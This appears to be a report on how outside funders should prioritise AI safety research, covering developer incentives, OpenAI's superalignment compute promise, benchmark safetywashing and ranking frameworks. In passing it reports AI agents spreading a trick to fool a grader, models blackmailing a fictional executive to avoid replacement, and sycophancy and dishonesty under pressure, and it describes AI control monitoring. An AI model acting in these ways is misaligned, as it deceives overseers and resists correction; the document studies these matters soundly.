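The call offers grants of up to $1 million for one or two years, and companies can't lead a project. Its selection criteria support the incentives argument. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, reviewers ask whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. So DeepMind is helping to fund research on the grounds that companies probably wouldn't do it for commercial reasons.

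The $10 million is also a small sum, enough for only ten of the largest grants even if DeepMind were paying all of it. An earlier grant from the AI Safety Fund went to a project on overseeing networks of agents. The Frontier Model Forum announced it as one of 11 grants totaling more than $5 million.

DeepMind was more active in this area than the zero in the table suggests. Before 2024 its researchers had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among agents, but the count missed this work because the papers' titles lacked the search terms or their first authors worked elsewhere. More recently, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) described a DeepMind experiment with 100 agents in which a trick for fooling the grader spread within 27 minutes. As companies sell more agents that deal with other companies' agents, they will have stronger commercial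 reasons to study such failures, though it may still be hard to tell whose agent caused a failure.

Safety by design means building AI systems in ways that make their safety easier to prove, instead of training a model and then searching it for faults. The prediction has held up best for this work, much of which is publicly funded. Delaney and colleagues report that ARIA put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams that specialise in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) and related mathematics.

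Developers have contributed to this area indirectly, through their gifts to AISI's Alignment Project. Its first round included "Scientist AI", a project of the nonprofit LawZero (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). LawZero wants to build a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. A company whose business depends on agents that pursue customers' goals has little reason to centre its research on such a system.

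Delaney and colleagues also predicted that companies would take up AI control if outsiders showed that it worked, and this prediction may matter more to funders. Control researchers assume that a model may be working against its developer and look for ways to use it safely anyway. In an early design from the nonprofit Redwood Research, a weaker but trusted model checks the stronger model's code and flags anything suspicious for people to review. None of the 80 papers was about control. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had a control team, DeepMind had a team covering control as part of its work on loss of control, and Arb Research could list 22 papers and posts on the subject from companies and others.

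Research on emergent misalignment developed similarly. An outside group, Truthful AI, published the first results with philanthropic support, and OpenAI then investigated the cause. Both cases suggest that a funder can change what companies find worth doing, though two cases don't prove that outside money brings in company money. A list of neglected areas therefore goes out of date quickly. A funder using the 2024 table two years later would have badly misjudged both control and model organisms.

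### Harm after release

Delaney and colleagues studied research on making models safe. Because much of the harm from AI depends on how people use it, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked more broadly in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from six American universities and five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft). With the help of an AI model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability.

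They then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation and copyright. Of all generative-AI papers, not just the safety papers, about 4 per cent of the companies' matched (the equivalent of 67 out of 1,527), compared with 6 per cent of the universities' (217 out of 3,578). Each institution received credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

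The difference between 4 and 6 per cent is too small to show that profit alone explains the neglect. University researchers neglected these risks almost as much as companies did, perhaps because they lacked data on how people used AI products. The search was also crude, since only 18 per cent of the finance papers and 26 per cent of the medical ones counted as safety research. Many of the matches were presumably about using AI in a bank or hospital rather than the dangers of doing so.

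The commercial pattern is clearer in individual topics. Companies produced 24 papers on accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, and universities produced 28. Relative to their total output, companies wrote about twice as much on this subject, where mistakes annoy paying customers. On misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer, companies wrote 8 papers and universities 53. Without the accuracy papers, the overall shares are about 3 per cent for companies and 5 per cent for universities.

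Companies published only six papers on what Strauss and colleagues call behavioural risks, including flattery and persuasion, and no paper from either group covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. A study that found a popular chatbot addictive could be expensive for its maker, because plaintiffs might use it in court and the obvious remedy might be to make the product less engaging.

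Strauss and colleagues think companies study the model itself and neglect its uses partly for commercial reasons and partly because of a philosophy focused on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future. The philosophy's influence is plausible, since many early safety researchers held such views, but counting papers can't separate the two causes. A company might study a model's hidden aims because its staff fear catastrophe, because it wants reliable products, or both.

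### What paper counts miss

A more recent count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), estimated what share of developers' published research is about safety. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. An AI model read each title and estimated the probability that the piece was about safety. The author rounded each estimate to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company over time. OpenAI's safety share was rising, DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's had fallen steadily.

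The fall at Anthropic may be an artefact of the count, which left out the separate alignment blog where the company publishes many of its safety results. DeepMind's share may be too low because it publishes a lot of work on biology, weather and other sciences that its rivals don't do. The count also gives a one-page blog post the same weight as a year's research by a large team.

The denominator is an even bigger problem. Companies seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable, since competitors would use it. If a company does ten secret capability projects and publishes one safety paper and one capability paper, safety makes up 50 per cent of its published research but only about 8 per cent of all its research. Safety's share of published research could rise simply because the company had become more secretive about its products.

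Safety research goes unpublished too, sometimes for good reasons. An explanation of how a safeguard works can help someone break it, so Delaney and colleagues suspect that robustness is less neglected than the number of papers suggests. Work that improves both safety and capability is valuable to competitors. And some researchers don't want to spend weeks writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cited reports that the company may be holding back work for competitive reasons. The 2026 count's author knows safety researchers at DeepMind who have found it harder to get permission to publish.

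Some public work isn't in papers either. OpenAI now publishes much of its safety research in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Strauss and colleagues excluded these, though they can run to 60 pages.

Staff numbers avoid some of these problems but depend even more on definitions. Arb Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, estimated that safety teams made up under 5 per cent of staff at each of five developers at the end of 2025, and under 1 per cent at one of them. The same review estimated that more than 500 people, mostly in developers' product-training teams, worked on improving models' behaviour through feedback and similar methods, while between 5 and 50 people worked on control across all organisations. These are rough guesses by reviewers who spent about two hours on each topic, but the errors would have to be enormous for control to be the larger group. Counting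 those 500 people as safety researchers would make developers' safety effort look far larger than counting only the dedicated teams.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI made the clearest public commitment of resources to safety research that any developer had yet made. It set up a team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to solve superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute, or computing power, is often scarcer than money for this kind of research.

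Six people familiar with the team's work told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that it never got the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI gave the team a much smaller allocation, which it reviewed every quarter. Executives routinely refused researchers' requests for extra chips between reviews. The team did publish a study of whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, but Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

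*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in which four people who worked on or closely with the team said it received between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Team members believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reportedly told him the promise had never been realistic.

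Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The 20 per cent also referred only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose the company had 100 units that year and doubled the amount annually. If the team received 20 units every year, its share would fall from 20 per cent to 2.5 per cent by the fourth year. If it received 20 units in total, spread evenly over the four years, its share would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

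The reported 1 to 2 per cent falls short even of the less generous version in its first year. OpenAI could have made up the difference later, but it disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that more researchers left in the following months, including the co-founder John Schulman.

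OpenAI later told US senators that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company. People on the team had understood it differently, and this broader reading made the promise almost impossible to check. If OpenAI counted learning from human feedback as safety work, it might have passed 20 per cent without changing anything.

Most of the evidence comes from anonymous current or former staff, who may have had grievances, and one of Kahn's sources disagreed with the others about when the problems began. But the ten sources across two publications, some of whom may be the same people, gave broadly the same account of the allocation, and OpenAI hasn't published figures that contradict it. When Leike left, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, said the company would keep raising the level of its safety work to match the stakes. They described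 a greater emphasis on testing models under development, which is closer to the product than the superalignment team's work was.

The promise had value to OpenAI even though the team didn't get the resources. Leike told The New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". A commitment can improve a company's reputation on the day it is announced, but the company has to provide the resources later, and outsiders can't see whether it does. To check a promise like this, they would need a fixed definition of safety work, a stated total and a regular account of the amount used. Developers' recent publications don't supply these. Google DeepMind's reported spending of £1.3 billion in 2024 leaves out most of the cost of computing for its Gemini models, according to Arb Research, and doesn't show how much went to safety.

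### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have studied industry funding for much longer. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Alice Fabbri and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies of how corporate money affects the choice of research questions. Nineteen compared topics by sponsor and showed that industry tended to favour research on products and activities it could sell. Seven used internal company documents to describe how companies had steered whole fields towards topics that supported their legal and political positions.

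The second strategy would be harder to detect in AI. A company could draw researchers away from studying addictive chatbots by funding enough interesting work on something else, without suppressing any research. The researchers could be honest and their results correct, but questions about addictive chatbots would still go unanswered.

Sponsorship also affects what studies conclude. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that a product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones would. The conclusions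 of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their results.

These comparisons don't prove that sponsors cause the bias, since companies may pay for trials mainly when they already expect success. But the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks of method, so a reviewer looking for ordinary mistakes would probably miss such bias. It can come, for example, from testing a treatment against a weak rival or from choosing which results to publish.

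Developers also set the terms of their own safety evaluations. They choose which dangers to test for, how hard to push the model and what counts as a pass. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass, and that paid outside testers may do the same to keep their clients. They therefore want governments and philanthropists to support evaluations however much companies spend on them. This is an exception to the rule of funding only what developers neglect, because the public sometimes needs a second answer to a question a developer has already answered.

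There is also reason to expect less bias in AI developers' research than the medical evidence suggests, because some developers have published unfavorable findings about their own work, while drug companies rarely publicize their products' faults. Anthropic has reported that its own models, along with those of other developers, would sometimes blackmail a fictional executive in a simulation to avoid being replaced. DeepMind published negative results about a popular interpretability method and scaled back its own work on it. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the findings.

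But developers chose which results to publish, and outsiders don't know what they withheld. Drug companies often have to register a trial before it starts, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if the results never appear. AI research has no general equivalent. A developer also employs the researchers, owns the model and controls access to it, so it has more influence over the work than a drug company usually has over a university study it sponsors.

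### The developers' case

Developers can reply that they do more and better safety research than this account of their incentives suggests, and some evidence supports them. Strauss and colleagues classified 16 per cent of the companies' generative-AI papers as safety research, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'. Other researchers cited the safety work of each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more often than that of any of the six universities. Researchers wouldn't keep citing work they found useless, though fame and access to famous models may explain some of the difference.

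Access to unreleased models gives developers an advantage. A dangerous behaviour may appear first in a model that the public can't use yet, and the developer can study it months before anyone else. It can examine the model at several points in training, and repeat the training with one factor changed to test whether that factor caused the behaviour. An outsider with access to only the finished product can usually do neither. The developer can also use its best internal models to speed up the research.

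Many of these experiments need a lot of computing power. A university might be able to test a training method on a small model, but the result may not hold for one a thousand times larger. The superalignment team's experience shows that working for a developer doesn't guarantee enough chips, though few of its members could have had more at a university.

Results from a developer's own research also reach users sooner. If its researchers find a better way to block requests for help with weapons, the company can build it into the next release, and millions of people will use the safer version. An outside researcher has to persuade the company first. This advantage is greatest for safeguards that cost little and don't annoy customers, since a company is most likely to adopt those.

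Finally, researchers' own motives influence research decisions, along with managers' concern for revenue. All three companies began with reducing the dangers of AI as one of their stated motives, and many of their researchers joined for that reason. Altman has said of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". Researchers with scarce skills can threaten to leave, so a company that wants to keep them has to tolerate some of their interests. Anthropic's early focus on interpretability is hard to explain without the convictions of the people who worked there.

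Staff values have only limited influence on what a company funds, however. Even though researchers may choose the questions, executives decide how many chips they get, as Leike's team discovered. Delaney and colleagues left values out of their analysis partly because they expected companies to become more driven by profit as the sums at stake grew. When committed people leave in protest, they lose their influence over that company, even if they continue the work elsewhere, as Leike did at Anthropic.

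The argument from access is also weaker for harms that appear after release. Developers hold the conversation logs and incident reports that researchers would need to find out whether chatbots manipulate people or give worse medical advice to some groups. Those records could also help someone sue the developer. A grant can pay for university researchers' time, but they can't start the study until a developer lets them see the data.

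## Choosing a standard for ranking research

AI developers leave more gaps in safety research than any outside funder can fill. They have spent little on research into multi-agent safety, safety by design and addictive chatbots, but that alone doesn't make any of these topics worth funding. To rank them, a funder needs a separate standard, and the available standards produce different rankings.

### Weinberg's criteria

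Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, faced this problem in 1963 for science in general. The US government's spending on research and development had grown from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. He thought society would eventually limit that growth, and that someone would then have to choose between fields as different as oceanography and particle physics. His essay "Criteria for Scientific Choice" later appeared in *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, a National Institutes of Health anthology for officials who manage research grants.

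Weinberg's internal criteria concern how well researchers in a field do their work: whether the field is ready for exploitation, and whether its people are competent. Only specialists can judge that. His external criteria concern why anyone else should pay:

- technological merit: whether the research serves a practical goal that is itself worthwhile
- scientific merit: how much the research helps neighbouring fields
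- social merit: how much it contributes to human welfare and values

"Internal" here means internal to a scientific field, not to a company. A developer that picks research to improve its product is using what Weinberg would call an external criterion, because its reason comes from outside the science.

He thought the external criteria mattered more, because a field can be full of brilliant people and still do little for anyone outside it. Expert panels rarely notice this about their own subject. He wrote that on such panels "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same", and he wanted to add members from neighbouring fields.

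Weinberg then graded five fields. Molecular biology did best on almost every criterion. Particle physics had excellent people and endless interesting problems, but he saw almost no direct benefit to human welfare, and it took talent that other fields needed. The behavioural sciences mattered to every part of life, but he doubted that researchers knew how to attack the main problems. He found crewed spaceflight remote from human affairs. He thought nuclear energy, his own field, deserved strong support, though he admitted he was biased. In Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two open letters* (1964), Victor Weisskopf, who then ran the particle physics laboratory CERN, disputed one important point but accepted all three external criteria.

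The criteria have no common scale, so a funder can't tell how much social merit makes up for a field that isn't ready. Usefulness is also hard to foresee. Weinberg conceded that nobody could have guessed that nuclear magnetic resonance would become a tool for working out chemical structures. He proposed funding small projects on competence and readiness alone, and applying the external criteria only when science became expensive. In AI safety, a funder could take a chance on a strange idea for £50,000 but ask much harder questions about a $160 million institute.

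### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Weinberg wanted molecular biology to get as much public support as it could absorb. He paid less attention to what the next dollar would add to a field that already had plenty. Coefficient Giving created a framework that includes this, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours developed it further in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It has three factors:

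- Importance is how much harm would be avoided if the problem were solved.
- Tractability is how much progress a given sum of extra money would buy.
- Neglectedness is how little everyone is already spending.

Experts can score a problem's importance and tractability, as they did in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), but a funder also needs to know how neglected the problem is. An extra $1 million increases spending in a $10 million field by 10 per cent and in a $1 billion field by 0.1 per cent. If tractability means the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in spending would solve, multiplying the three factors gives the good done per dollar.

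Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, reached almost the same result by comparing funding research now with investing the money for a year and funding it then. He assumed that each extra dollar adds less to the chance of success as total spending grows. In his model, the value of research now is the benefit of a solution times a measure of tractability, divided by the money already spent. If two problems have the same chance of eventual success, one that may need a thousand times the spending so far is only a third as tractable as one that may need ten times. Errors about difficulty therefore matter less than one might expect, unless the problem is impossible or far out of reach.

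Neglectedness is the easiest of the three factors to misuse. 80,000 Hours warns that it is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons, such as not caring about the people it affects. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that other funders may have stayed away because they know something about the problem that a newcomer doesn't. Narrow definitions can also mislead. "Combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because it picks out a promising part of the larger problem. Similarly, someone seeking money for lie detectors could make them look neglected by not counting the rest of interpretability.

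### The value of the next grant

For a single grant, the three factors fit into one formula:

V = S × [p(F + g) − p(F)]

V is the marginal value of the grant. S is the harm avoided if the problem is solved, F is what everyone already spends on it, and g is the size of the grant. p(F) is the probability that spending F will solve the problem, so the bracket is the increase in that probability that the grant buys. One simple curve for this probability is:

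p(F) = m(1 − e^(−F/k))

Here m is the highest probability that any amount of money could achieve, and k determines how quickly the probability approaches m as spending rises. Spending k achieves 63 per cent of m, and spending four times k achieves 98 per cent. S stands for importance and F for neglectedness, while m and k together describe tractability.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. The grant is $10 million, k is $100 million, and S is measured in arbitrary units of harm.

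| Area | S | m | F | Chance of success before the grant | After | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.6 | $400M | 58.90% | 59.01% | 0.10 |
| B | 40 | 0.4 | $20M | 7.3% | 10.4% | 1.25 |
| B, with hidden spending | 40 | 0.4 | $300M | 38.0% | 38.2% | 0.08 |

Area A is more important and more likely to succeed, but a grant to B does about 12 times as much good because other funders have already bought nearly all the progress that money can buy in A. B would remain the better choice until its own funding reached about $268 million. If neither area had any funding, the grant would be worth 5.7 in A and 1.5 in B, so it should go to A.

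The ranking doesn't depend much on the exact curve. Cotton-Barratt argues that expected benefits often grow roughly with the logarithm of spending, which makes returns fall more slowly in a crowded field. With a logarithmic curve and the same values of S and m, B's lead shrinks from twelvefold to about fourfold. Changing k for A doesn't put it ahead of B, since the most favourable value gives A only about 0.55.

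Other kinds of work follow neither curve. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to clear a pile of rubbish, where each dollar removes about the same amount however much others have paid. Running an established safety test on more models may be similar. *against neglectedness* objects that some work does little good until all the parts are in place. A mathematical proof that an AI system is safe, for example, may be worth little while one step is missing. Almost all the benefit could then come from the last $10 million, so a funder should join a well-funded effort or stay out.

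### What hidden spending does to the ranking

The last row of the table shows that if developers have secretly spent $280 million on B, the value of a grant to B falls from 1.25 to 0.08 and A becomes the better choice, even though the danger and the quality of the research haven't changed. The funder had the wrong number for F, and developers don't publish the right one.

But a mere suspicion of hidden spending shouldn't change the decision. Even if there is a 50 per cent chance that it exists, a grant to B is worth 0.66 on average, more than six times as much as a grant to A. The funder would have to be about 98 per cent sure of the hidden spending before switching to A.

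Disclosure is worth more when there is a decent third option. Suppose a grant to area C would be worth 0.5. Without disclosure, the funder chooses B and gets 0.66 on average. With disclosure, it chooses B when nobody else is funding it and C otherwise, which averages 0.87, about a third more good from the same grant. Developers could make this possible by publishing a yearly total for each research area under common definitions, without revealing any results.

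Secret spending may also achieve less than the formula assumes. If one company finds a good safeguard and keeps it secret, only that company's users benefit, and outsiders can't check that it works. A grant to reproduce the result publicly could then be well worthwhile, even though F looks high.

Commercial research that helps with safety by accident causes a similar difficulty. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort and leaves it out of the neglectedness score, lowering the tractability score instead because companies will already have tried many of the promising approaches. A funder can account for this work in either score if it does so consistently, but leaving it out of both makes the problem look more promising than it is.

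### Testing whether the work counts as safety

The formula also assumes that the grant pays for safety, but the money might mainly produce more capable models, which developers would build anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in safety benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. The paper defines safetywashing as presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

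The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They combined these into one capability score for each model, giving more weight to the tests that best separated the models. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and measured how closely that ranking correlated with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, zero means no relation, and minus 100 per cent means the reverse order.

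| Safety benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Used in research on supervising very capable models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
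| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated with general ability to a similar degree, so a company could raise its score on them just by training a bigger model. The negative correlations are more worrying, because they mean that more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

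Sometimes the scoring is at fault. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it reports 70 per cent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy across language models was 95.5 per cent. For a measure of calibration error alone, the correlation was only 20.1 per cent. Someone who compared models by Brier score could easily mistake a more knowledgeable model for a better-calibrated one.

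Ren and colleagues give three reasons for safetywashing: people assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. Funders who reward the label are therefore partly to blame.

The practical advice is to fund problems that will persist as models improve. In the formula, a high correlation suggests that developers' entire capabilities budget is already helping to solve the problem, so F is much larger than it looks.

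### How far to trust the test

A correlation across existing models doesn't show that capability causes safety. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, one reader notes that newer models are more capable and may also have had more safety training, which could produce the correlation by itself. A researcher could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received special safety treatment. One of the study's researchers replies that the correlations are only a "practical starting point" and work best among models with similar training. The correlations can also change over time. TruthfulQA, for example, was more weakly correlated with scale among earlier, less capable models.

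A low correlation doesn't prove quality either, since a test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero. And a problem that bigger models will solve may hurt people in the meantime. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their test doesn't cover the subject of about a quarter of the developers' papers that Delaney and colleagues counted.

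Later work supports the advice to separate safety from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by testing whether models that know the right answer state falsehoods under pressure. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated 87.3 per cent with accuracy but −59.9 per cent with honesty. A benchmark that combined the two could have shown progress while honesty declined.

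Benchmarks with the same label may not measure the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Tests of the same general ability usually ranked the models in a similar order, but tests of bias or of refusing harmful requests often didn't. Using an AI model as the judge increased agreement between benchmarks more than covering the same subject did. Bias may have several independent parts, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, so disagreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad.

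One example is the bias benchmark BBQ. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might one that reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias score that companies report for a new model.

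A model can even look safe because it is incompetent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A small Llama model had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models compared, but on another benchmark, R-Judge, it recognised only 4 per cent of harmless records as harmless. R-Judge is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would get a higher main score than five of the 21 models tested.

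Wang and colleagues also show how easily small samples mislead. They found what looked like a strong trade-off between these two benchmarks when they tested seven models, but the correlation went from −0.64 to +0.02 when they used 18. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that the choice of benchmark can also reverse the ranking of models.

Even a sound benchmark may be a poor measure of S, the harm avoided. Of the 210 safety benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 79 per cent reduce safety to a pass or fail rate and ignore severity. On such a benchmark, an insult and a usable recipe for a nerve agent could each count as one failure.

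A funder can avoid several of these problems by keeping the model fixed. If researchers test one model before and after adding a new safeguard, a gain in safety without a similar gain in capability is good evidence that the work counts as safety progress. They should use more than one benchmark and check that the gain doesn't come from the model getting worse at everything. Ren and colleagues doubt that the wider field will follow such a rule, because it is easier to raise a score by using a better model. But a funder can make it a condition of a grant.

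### Rival standards

The formula ranks research by expected value, the harm avoided multiplied by the probability of avoiding it. Some people reject that standard even when they accept the numbers. To see where the alternative standards differ, suppose a funder has $10 million and three possible projects. Under an early forecast, AI systems that hide their aims become a serious danger within five years, and under a late forecast they don't. The table gives invented figures for the harm each project would avoid.

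| Research | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden aims in AI models | 100 | 2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 50 | 10 |
| Stopping fraud with cloned voices | 8 | 12 |

If the forecasts are equally likely, the first project is worth 51 on average, the second 30 and the third 10. A funder who ranks projects by expected value will choose the first, on hidden aims.

A standard of protecting people who are already being harmed would favour the fraud project, the only one of the three with many victims today. Müller and Spielkamp defend a standard of this kind based on rights. They think benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, so no number in the first row could settle the ranking. Judging by AlgorithmWatch's own work, they might also fund research on algorithmic discrimination, the working conditions of people who train AI, and chatbots'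 safeguards against election misinformation. Its researchers found that these safeguards failed to recognise and protect regional candidates in Germany and Switzerland.

An advantage of this standard is that researchers can study harm that already exists and see whether their work reduces it. But research takes time, so if the early forecast is right, a funder who waits for victims will start too late. Müller and Spielkamp also consider future dangers. They suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe. They think longtermists neglect such routes because they are harder to model than a direct failure of AI, although they admit that this would need empirical research.

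A second alternative is to look for research that does reasonably well whichever forecast is right. The simplest version compares the worst results, which are 2 for hidden aims, 10 for monitoring and 8 for fraud, so monitoring ranks first. Another version minimises regret, the gap between what a project achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. Monitoring could fall short by 50 if the early forecast is right, while hidden aims could fall short by only 10 if the late one is, so hidden aims ranks first. A funder therefore needs to define "robust" before using it to guide a grant. Both versions also depend on which forecasts the funder includes, because one extreme scenario can change the answer, however unlikely it is.

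Spreading bets would give each project a third of the money. If results are proportional to spending, this avoids about 53 units of harm under the early forecast and 8 under the late one. That is close to the result of funding monitoring alone and, at even odds, much worse on average than funding only the work on hidden aims. The case for spreading is better when the estimates are doubtful, because small grants can show which approaches work. It is also better when returns diminish. In the earlier example, the best way to divide the existing $420 million would have been about $276 million for A and $144 million for B.

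Spreading money across topics isn't enough if they share an assumption. For example, three projects that rely on reading a model's written reasoning could all fail if models stopped reasoning in readable text. A funder following this standard would therefore keep some money for an approach like safety by design, even if it ranked low on expected value. But spreading money thinly doesn't work for research that is useful only when complete.

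A veto for affected people removes projects instead of ranking them. Suppose the fraud researchers want to call pensioners with cloned voices, without warning, to see who hands over money. The present-harm standard favours the project, but pensioners could veto it. The funder would then have to change the design or pay for something else, such as tests with volunteers who know they may get a fake call.

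The veto needs narrow limits because AI could affect almost everyone, and if everyone could block research, nothing would get funded. A veto makes most sense for people who would bear the risks of the research itself. Even then, blocking a study can leave others exposed to harm it might have prevented, and they cannot overrule that decision.

### Do the numbers only hide guesses?

Müller and Spielkamp object that expected-value estimates look more exact than they are, and this also applies to the invented examples here. If research on hidden aims would avoid 10 units of harm under the early forecast instead of 100, monitoring would be better under both forecasts. Nobody can measure which figure is right.

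Defenders of expected value can reply that every choice implies guesses of this kind. With the figures in the table, fraud research has the highest expected value if the chance that the early forecast is right is below about 5 per cent. Monitoring is best between 5 and 14 per cent, and research on hidden aims is best above 14 per cent. A funder who picks monitoring but refuses to discuss probabilities is acting as if the chance were between 5 and 14 per cent, and writing that guess down would at least let other people argue with it.

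This reply works against funders who want to prevent as much harm as possible but would rather not give numbers. It works less well against a rights-based funder, who might fund fraud research whatever the odds because fraud victims have a claim to protection now. That choice implies no particular view about hidden aims, but the funder is still guessing that the research will succeed, because a project that can't work doesn't protect anyone's rights.

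Precise estimates are often unnecessary. In this example, the funder only has to decide whether the early forecast has more or less than a 14 per cent chance of being right. If every plausible estimate is on the same side of 14 per cent, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice between monitoring and hidden aims. If informed people put the chance anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent, any of the three projects could come first, and the funder should publish that range along with its reasons for the choice.

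## Using expert judgement to set the rankings

Funders can't directly measure how important or tractable a research area is, so they ask experts, usually through a scored survey or a negotiated consensus. In a survey, experts rate research areas independently and the organisers average the ratings. This gives the funder an order of priority, though it may rest on the judgement of a handful of people. In a negotiated consensus, experts comment on a shared text until it reflects what most of them accept. The text draws on many more people but often doesn't rank the areas.

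### The scored survey

O'Brien and colleagues, several of them at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. They identified most of these researchers from the key papers they had written on each area. Fifty-three (about 10%) took part and gave 546 assessments, an average of about five per area.

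For each area, respondents marked how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: "resolving the core challenges of this sub-area", and putting the solutions into practice, "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million", spread over two years, would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges.

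O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages, so the highest possible score is 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings for both statements. The table shows the top eight and three others.

| Rank | Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
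| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding abilities that tests miss or models hide | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
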